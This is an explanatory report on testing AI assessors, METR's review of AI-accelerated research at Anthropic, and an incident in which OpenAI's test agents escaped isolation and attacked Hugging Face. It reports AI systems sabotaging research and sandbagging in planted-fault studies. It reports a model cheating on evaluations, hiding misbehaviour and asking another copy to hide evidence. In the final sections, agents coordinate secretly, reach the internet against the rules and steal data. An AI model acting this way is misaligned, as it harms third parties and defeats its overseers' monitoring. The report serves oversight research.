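The best AI models probably do better. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws on average, although it could not run experiments. But when Shenoy and colleagues pooled every report from people and models, 13 of the 33 planted flaws had still not been fully identified. One person planted all the flaws and already knew the honest result of each project. The 90-minute sessions were also much shorter than the time an assessor would take on a major risk report. Shenoy and colleagues also think people with more experience of safety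 research might do significantly better.

### How little a few successes prove

Anthropic has tested its own procedure with a better result. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two clean ones. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours with an automated testing agent's reports and transcripts, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and scores were enough to identify only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of transcripts. Bowman found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

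The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was an easy test, as the title acknowledges. It was also a short one. If an assessor has a detection rate d, the chance of finding all of n independent faults is d multiplied by itself n times, or dⁿ. An assessor with a rate of only 40% would find three out of three 6.4% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would produce such a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is

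0.05^(1/n)

which is called the 95% lower bound.

| Faults planted, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

An assessor who catches three out of three planted faults may still miss more than half of all such faults. Even one miss weakens the result, since catching nine out of ten gives a lower bound of about 61% on the detection rate. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Bowman flagged neither of two clean models, which rules out only false alarm rates above about 78%.

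The formula also assumes that the faults are independent, which they rarely are. Both of the UK institute's sandbaggers came from the same original model and learned to imitate the same weaker one. Two of the sabotaged projects in Shenoy and colleagues' study were so alike that the researchers counted them as one attack in part of their analysis. Ten variations on one trick may provide little more evidence than a single fault. Even with independent faults, the test measures the detection rate only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

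### The gas-powered alarm clock

Outside AI, investigators have tested a whole certification scheme without warning the people who ran it. Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake companies with websites and rented mailboxes. They sought the label for 20 products that did not exist.

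Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the scheme jointly with the Department of Energy, said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because the efficiency figures looked plausible and an automated system had handled the application. Another certified product was an "air cleaner" shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

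The two rejections are the most useful part of the result. In both cases the rules required a designated outside body to verify the product, and officials followed up. When they contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested a ventilating fan, it had no record of the product. The air cleaner was also supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials accepted an email from the fake company. The requirement for outside verification worked only when officials contacted the outside body. An AI assessor who takes a developer's word about its internal test results is in much the same position as the officials who accepted the email.

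Officials told GAO that they were moving to stricter screening, with independent laboratories testing most types of product before certification. *Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reported in April that the programme might be overhauled and that Senator Susan Collins, who had requested the investigation, would propose changes of her own. It is unclear how much of this the fake products caused, because the agencies' plan dated from December 2009, three months before GAO published, and the Environmental Protection Agency's own inspector general had criticised self-certification in 2007. The test may have made it harder for officials to delay a reform they had already planned.

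### Whether planted faults are too easy

Researchers usually plant a fault by retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that this leaves traces in the model's internal activity, which help an assessor work out what the retraining was for. A fault that develops during ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the method of planting a fault affects how easily it is found. The researchers used seven methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models displayed each quirk about equally often. The success of tools that read a model's internals still varied widely with the method. Quirks blended into a model's original training were often harder to find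 than quirks added afterwards, and quirks learned by imitating another model's output were generally much harder to find. The researchers conclude that success on existing test models is a doubtful guide to success on real ones.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The UK institute trained its models to sandbag directly, so they didn't need to write out a plan that an assessor might have read. Other planted faults are hard to find because the training meant to instil them had little effect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from a smaller version of the AuditBench collection. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If an assessor finds nothing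 in one of the other six, the fault may not have been planted successfully.

The worst gap concerns deliberate evasion. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing test model reliably detects when it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. Shenoy and colleagues' human saboteur gives some idea of what such a model might achieve. He rated how easy each of his attacks would be to catch, and no person or AI model found any of the flaws in the two he expected to be hardest to catch.

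These doubts weaken good results more than bad ones. An assessor who finds an easy planted fault may still miss a subtle natural one, but an assessor who misses the easy fault will probably miss the subtle one too. The poor scores in the sandbagging and sabotage experiments are therefore more informative than Anthropic's perfect score.

Assessors who know they are in a game may also try harder or accuse more freely. Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that half the projects were sabotaged, whereas a real assessor expects most work to be honest and has a relationship with the developer to protect. More suspicion alone does not help much. When the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging a project from a 54% chance of sabotage, as estimated by the assessor, to 30%, the detection rate rose from 51% to 82%, but the false alarm rate rose from 31% to 73%.

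Passing a game also doesn't show how the developer would respond to the findings, since all of these experiments end when the assessors hand in their answers. The Energy Star investigation went further by testing the decision to certify, but it didn't involve a company that would have to withdraw a costly product.

### A blind test in a real engagement

A more realistic test would put the fault into an actual assessment. The developer and the assessor would agree in advance that some assessments will contain a fault, but the assessor would not know which ones. A referee independent of both would choose the fault, because a developer would be tempted to choose an easy one. The fault might be in a retrained copy of the model that the developer presents as its release candidate, or in an experiment that supports its risk report. The referee would confirm that the fault exists and leave other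 assessments unaltered to count false alarms. The assessor would get the usual access and number of days.

The referee would also have to seal a description of the fault before work began. Otherwise, a developer caught in a real misstatement could claim that it had been part of the test. The referee could also study how executives respond to the finding by not telling them the fault was planted until they have decided what to do. The referee could then disclose the test before anyone publishes a false alarm about a real product.

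All of this takes time that assessors already lack, and results accumulate slowly. An assessor who does six engagements a year, with a fault planted in each, would need to catch every fault for almost five years to show a detection rate of 90%. Pooling results across assessors would be faster but would give less information about each one.

An auditor could meet all the state rules on independence and registration with a detection rate of only 10%. Anthropic has run the closest thing to a blind test so far, but it used a lightweight version of its own audit and no outside assessor. The UK AI Security Institute already knows how to build faulty models and keep the faults secret, so it could run such tests, although it would then be grading organisations that do the same work it does.

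## A finding followed from report to response: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because it was using AI to do the research. Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for this kind of acceleration. METR had been criticising Anthropic's reports on the subject since the spring, so the public record covers the finding from METR's early objections to Anthropic's response.

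### Why faster research can be dangerous

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Better models speed up this research, which in turn produces better models sooner. If the effect is strong enough, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. Anthropic warned investors of this in its IPO prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

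Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, has long had a threshold for automated research. In 2025 the company would have added security if a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers or speed up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the current threshold is met if a model can do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles from its baseline rate.

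To judge whether the pace has doubled, Anthropic compares it with the fastest pace it ever sustained without significant help from AI, and also with the pace it would expect without that help. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but hasn't yet seen it.

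Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Someone who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for training runs to finish, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

### What METR objected to in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understood that field best. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised in March.

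On 8 May METR published a longer critique, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 49%. METR also objected to the wording. Employees read at the top that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

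METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress might still be much faster and just as dangerous. A survey about replacing a researcher could miss this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had made its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and it would have graded some of its objections critical if the answers had been inadequate.

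### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped only two objections from the second version.

The more serious correction concerned a miscount. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees it had followed up with never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. The other correction was to add the word "modest" to Anthropic's description of the software improvements, because omitting it slightly overstated the survey's findings.

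Both corrections made the report more accurate, but neither addressed METR's main objections, and its verdict is the same in both versions. METR advised readers to use the original. Even the original was out of date in one respect, because Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

METR also recommended measures that would reveal acceleration earlier, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power and how much the company spent on research. By August, Anthropic was reporting on leading indicators of acceleration. METR's recommendation may have contributed to this, but Anthropic was already monitoring itself for acceleration in the spring and had shared some of the results.

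### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

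METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

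The public statement was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers who knew only that the figure was below two could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have told them more. In its review of 5 November, it wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

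METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's finding was that the public account was more reassuring than the private evidence supported, not that Anthropic had hidden a clear crossing of the threshold. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have found that discrepancy.

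The correction took 16 weeks from 15 July. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would once have taken 32 weeks. The review also depended on management being willing to arrange it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

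### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project, which it published the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded access that Anthropic announced in October, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

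The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also did about 15 staff interviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it took their scores from Anthropic's records.

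The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the best score among Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
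| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models also make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more likely. From the public models alone, one could argue that the company made a single jump in early 2026 and then returned to its old pace.

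The 95% interval looks more precise than it is because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing one technical assumption, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure with other developers' models may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

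METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so benchmarks may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Anthropic may also have made unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much better models were in practice.

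### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had no experiment in which Anthropic did its research without AI, so it inferred AI's contribution by examining other explanations. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started increasing its training computing power faster than before. Other causes were harder to rule out. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025.

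The interviews suggested how AI might be speeding up research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. METR heard that most of the help still came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In May, METR had said that Anthropic's argument left out a similar case, in which research accelerates long before AI fully automates it.

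Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because answering took almost no effort and a person's productivity is a poor guide to how fast a whole company works.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October, but stressed that this was uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7.

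Whether that meets the policy's threshold depends on how strictly Anthropic applies its comparisons. Progress has doubled relative to the old pace, but not quite doubled relative to what the company could do today without AI. With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet the second comparison. The choice of old pace also matters, because the policy refers to the fastest pace Anthropic ever sustained without significant help from AI, and METR's baseline may have been a slow period.

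People at METR disagreed. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from the public version and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

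METR's researchers had not expected a marked acceleration, because each improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. Their finding is more believable because it contradicted their expectations. But METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and commented on its work, so it could easily have repeated any mistake they made.

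METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of a significant obstacle. It had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as more information arrived, and was not confident in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, better models could speed up research further, which makes the finding serious even though METR agreed that the July models posed little risk.

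### The redactions and the case for them

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

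Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He did not dispute the estimate. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

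This is a good reason to withhold a description of the methods. If Anthropic has found a much cheaper way to train a model, publishing it would help every competitor. The reason is weaker for forecasts of how future models will score, which METR also could not share. A forecast doesn't show competitors how to reach the score, though a very high one might encourage them to spend more. Because commercial interest and safety are both reasons for secrecy here, outsiders can't tell which one explains any particular redaction.

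The evidence could also be checked without being published. thezvi proposed that Congress ask for the full report, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators or their experts could then examine METR's reasoning without giving the material to competitors.

### The declaration

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold through its prospectus, which it revised twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions and found that on 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said then that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

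METR published on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, and removed the sentence about its current models. It said it based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the safety document judged only Mythos 5.2, while the declaration also took in Anthropic's overall pace and the models it expected to build next. But anyone who read only the safety document would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

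### Whether METR's finding caused it

The dates don't show whether METR influenced Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days, and METR's report came out in between. Anthropic's statement of 2 November, three days before METR published, seems to suggest that the company acted independently, but it doesn't prove it. METR had finished its work on 29 October, its staff had been meeting Anthropic's experts for weeks, and Anthropic must have read the report before publication to redact it. Anthropic's admission that it had been slow to notice acceleration in the past also appeared that same week.

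There is better evidence that a declaration was coming anyway. In the private August report, Anthropic already considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded two. Its published estimates then rose from at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, both before METR's figure came out. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. On 12 September, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

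The sale of shares gave Anthropic another reason to make the declaration. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus, and Anthropic would have risked this by telling them it was nowhere near the threshold while its own staff thought otherwise. This would explain why the declaration appeared in a financial document. The lawyers may also have insisted on more candour because they knew METR was about to publish, in which case both explanations are partly right.

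Anthropic's stated reasons only partly match METR's evidence. Anthropic cites its overall rate of progress, which METR had measured. But it also based the decision on its expectations of future models, and said specifically that it was not relying on what it had seen from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted a conclusion close to METR's without agreeing that the doubling had already happened.

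Anthropic would probably have declared the threshold met within months even without METR, though METR may have brought the declaration forward and made it harder to put off. METR's effect on what the public knows is much clearer. Without it, the public would still have the August statement that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, and nobody outside the company would know about the 1.97 figure.

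The case is also a fairly easy test of how Anthropic handles bad news. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it appeals to investors, and Anthropic was about to ask them for money. The finding was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but it did not threaten a product or a release. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to sell would put far more pressure on the company.

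### What the declaration committed Anthropic to do

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy contains plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". None of the company plans that Zinner describes involves pausing training or delaying a release.

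The most specific plan, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees as well as models. Anthropic also plans ambitious research on security, and systematic checks for harmful aims in its models, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and tools that examine the models' internal workings. Finally, it runs bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding and reporting ways around its safeguards, and it wants its own staff to find more of these than all the outsiders combined.

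Anthropic is to describe its progress on these plans in its risk reports, subject to external review. Most of the plans would be hard to check from outside. An assessor with internal access could find out what share of development activity the company records, or compare how many weaknesses its staff and the bounty participants found, but would find it much harder to decide whether research on security was ambitious enough.

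When Anthropic made the declaration, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, there was no public sign that it had changed how it trained or released models in response. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, its position on the threshold and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. It had said it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude build new models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight.

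To count as a response to the finding, that report would have to include measures that Anthropic was not already taking, with their start dates. A list of existing programmes would show only that the company had been preparing for the threshold. Dated forecasts from before METR began work in August would show when Anthropic first expected to meet the threshold, which would help settle how much METR contributed.

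### What the public can check

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's public statements, as Zinner did with the three versions of the prospectus. They can also test the released models and calculate how quickly they have improved. But they can't examine the data on training methods, the forecasts, or METR's full analysis of what might slow progress. Even if Anthropic published all of it, people might still disagree, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

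The scores of unreleased models are the main reason to believe that the faster pace has lasted. If Anthropic eventually sells those models, anyone will be able to test them, and scores well below the ones METR relied on would cast doubt on its estimate of 1.9. Matching scores would confirm the data but would not show how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because that depends on evidence that stays inside the company.

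The declaration itself is much harder to test. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so no result in 2027 could clearly show that the declaration was wrong. A forecast with a number and a date would let the public hold the company to its prediction, even if Anthropic gave the forecast privately to an assessor who could later publish whether it came true.

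## When an incident reveals what evaluation missed: OpenAI and Hugging Face

METR measured Anthropic's pace of research because both organisations wanted it measured, but an incident tests external evaluation without anyone's agreement. The fault it exposes is real, nobody has chosen how hard it is to find, and once it has caused damage, people can check what the assessors had examined.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About two weeks earlier, METR had published an evaluation of one of the models involved. A single incident can show what assessors weren't examining, but not how often they find serious problems, because nobody counts the disasters that evaluation prevented.

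### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model with its own task, on exercises from a test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident.

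Agents that were stuck on these exercises began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

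About 95% of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to selected partners on 26 June, as R&D World reported.

### What METR had examined

METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on the day of that limited release. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

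METR tried to estimate the longest software task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. No public model that METR had tested with the same software had cheated as much.

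METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It focused on capability because it thought current models' limited capability did more than their good behaviour to prevent a catastrophe. It did not assess hacking separately. OpenAI did, and rated Sol "High", one level below the top of its scale.

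METR reported that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring because it thought that OpenAI, having caught these faults, would probably also catch worse ones, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a pre-release evaluation could not settle this, since an assessor would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

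The reassurance depended on monitoring with a large gap. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but not the evaluations in which the incident took place. On 26 June, the day METR published, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service.

### A gap more than a miss

An assessor has missed a problem if it was within the scope of the assessment and the assessor didn't find it. If the problem was never in scope, the framework has a gap.

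Neither of two METR assessments covered the research model. The June evaluation covered only Sol. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had assessed the most capable internal models of four developers, including OpenAI, but it did that work in February and March, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI began reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its new research models in May and June.

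The agents' environment was also out of scope. An assessor who sends prompts to a model from outside never sees the internal service through which hundreds of copies learned to communicate. Even a thorough evaluation of the research model might have found that it persistently cheated without predicting what many copies would do together.

Sol is harder to classify. METR found that Sol was prone to cheat, which was one of the main causes of the incident, but did not test whether it would attack another company to do so. METR came closest to a miss when it inferred that OpenAI's monitoring was better than it was, though it had told readers that it couldn't check this.

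OpenAI's own tests provide a clearer example of a miss. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations.

Better tests or more time can help assessors find problems they overlooked, but not problems in areas the framework doesn't let them examine. Suppose the areas they can examine contain half of a developer's serious problems, and they find 60% of those. They will have found 30% of all the developer's serious problems, and even perfect tests would raise that only to 50%. Readers need this overall percentage to judge whether the developer is safe, but most published assessments give no way to estimate it.

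A wider scope would probably have helped in this case. During hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Only two of the actions involved Sol, so an assessor who made few attempts might still have seen nothing. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already described 44 incidents at major developers, some involving agents that escaped from test environments or hid what they had done. Assessors therefore knew about this kind of failure two months before the break-in, but they had no access to the model that would produce a much larger example.

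### The signals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had better access than any assessor, and they saw parts of the problem on three occasions. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, and they took it offline and rebuilt it. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

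According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have". Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had known since late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, that its models were getting online.

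People detected the problem, but the warning never reached anyone who both understood it and would stop the work. An outside assessor might have made a difference if a rule had required OpenAI to pass on what its staff saw. OpenAI shared some internal incidents with METR in June, but METR described them only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the message board was among them.

### Three investigators and six days

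After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and the three organisations agreed on terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood published the result, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

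The investigators were to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or what agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them were also out of scope.

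OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit to its offices, then invited the investigators back for two more visits of two days each. Cotra said that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board.

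Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Three people could not read them in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the models under investigation. Sol overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

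The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but were not confident that they would have caught any. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones reported that he had no strong reason to think Sol would sabotage the investigation, but doubted that people could say the same of future models.

Despite this weakness, the counts are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the dataset itself held a bit over 90% of that activity. The breakdown of the agents' motives is much less reliable, because it depends on Sol's reading of 100 transcripts and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

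### What the investigation added

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and some had ethical doubts, but very few held back.

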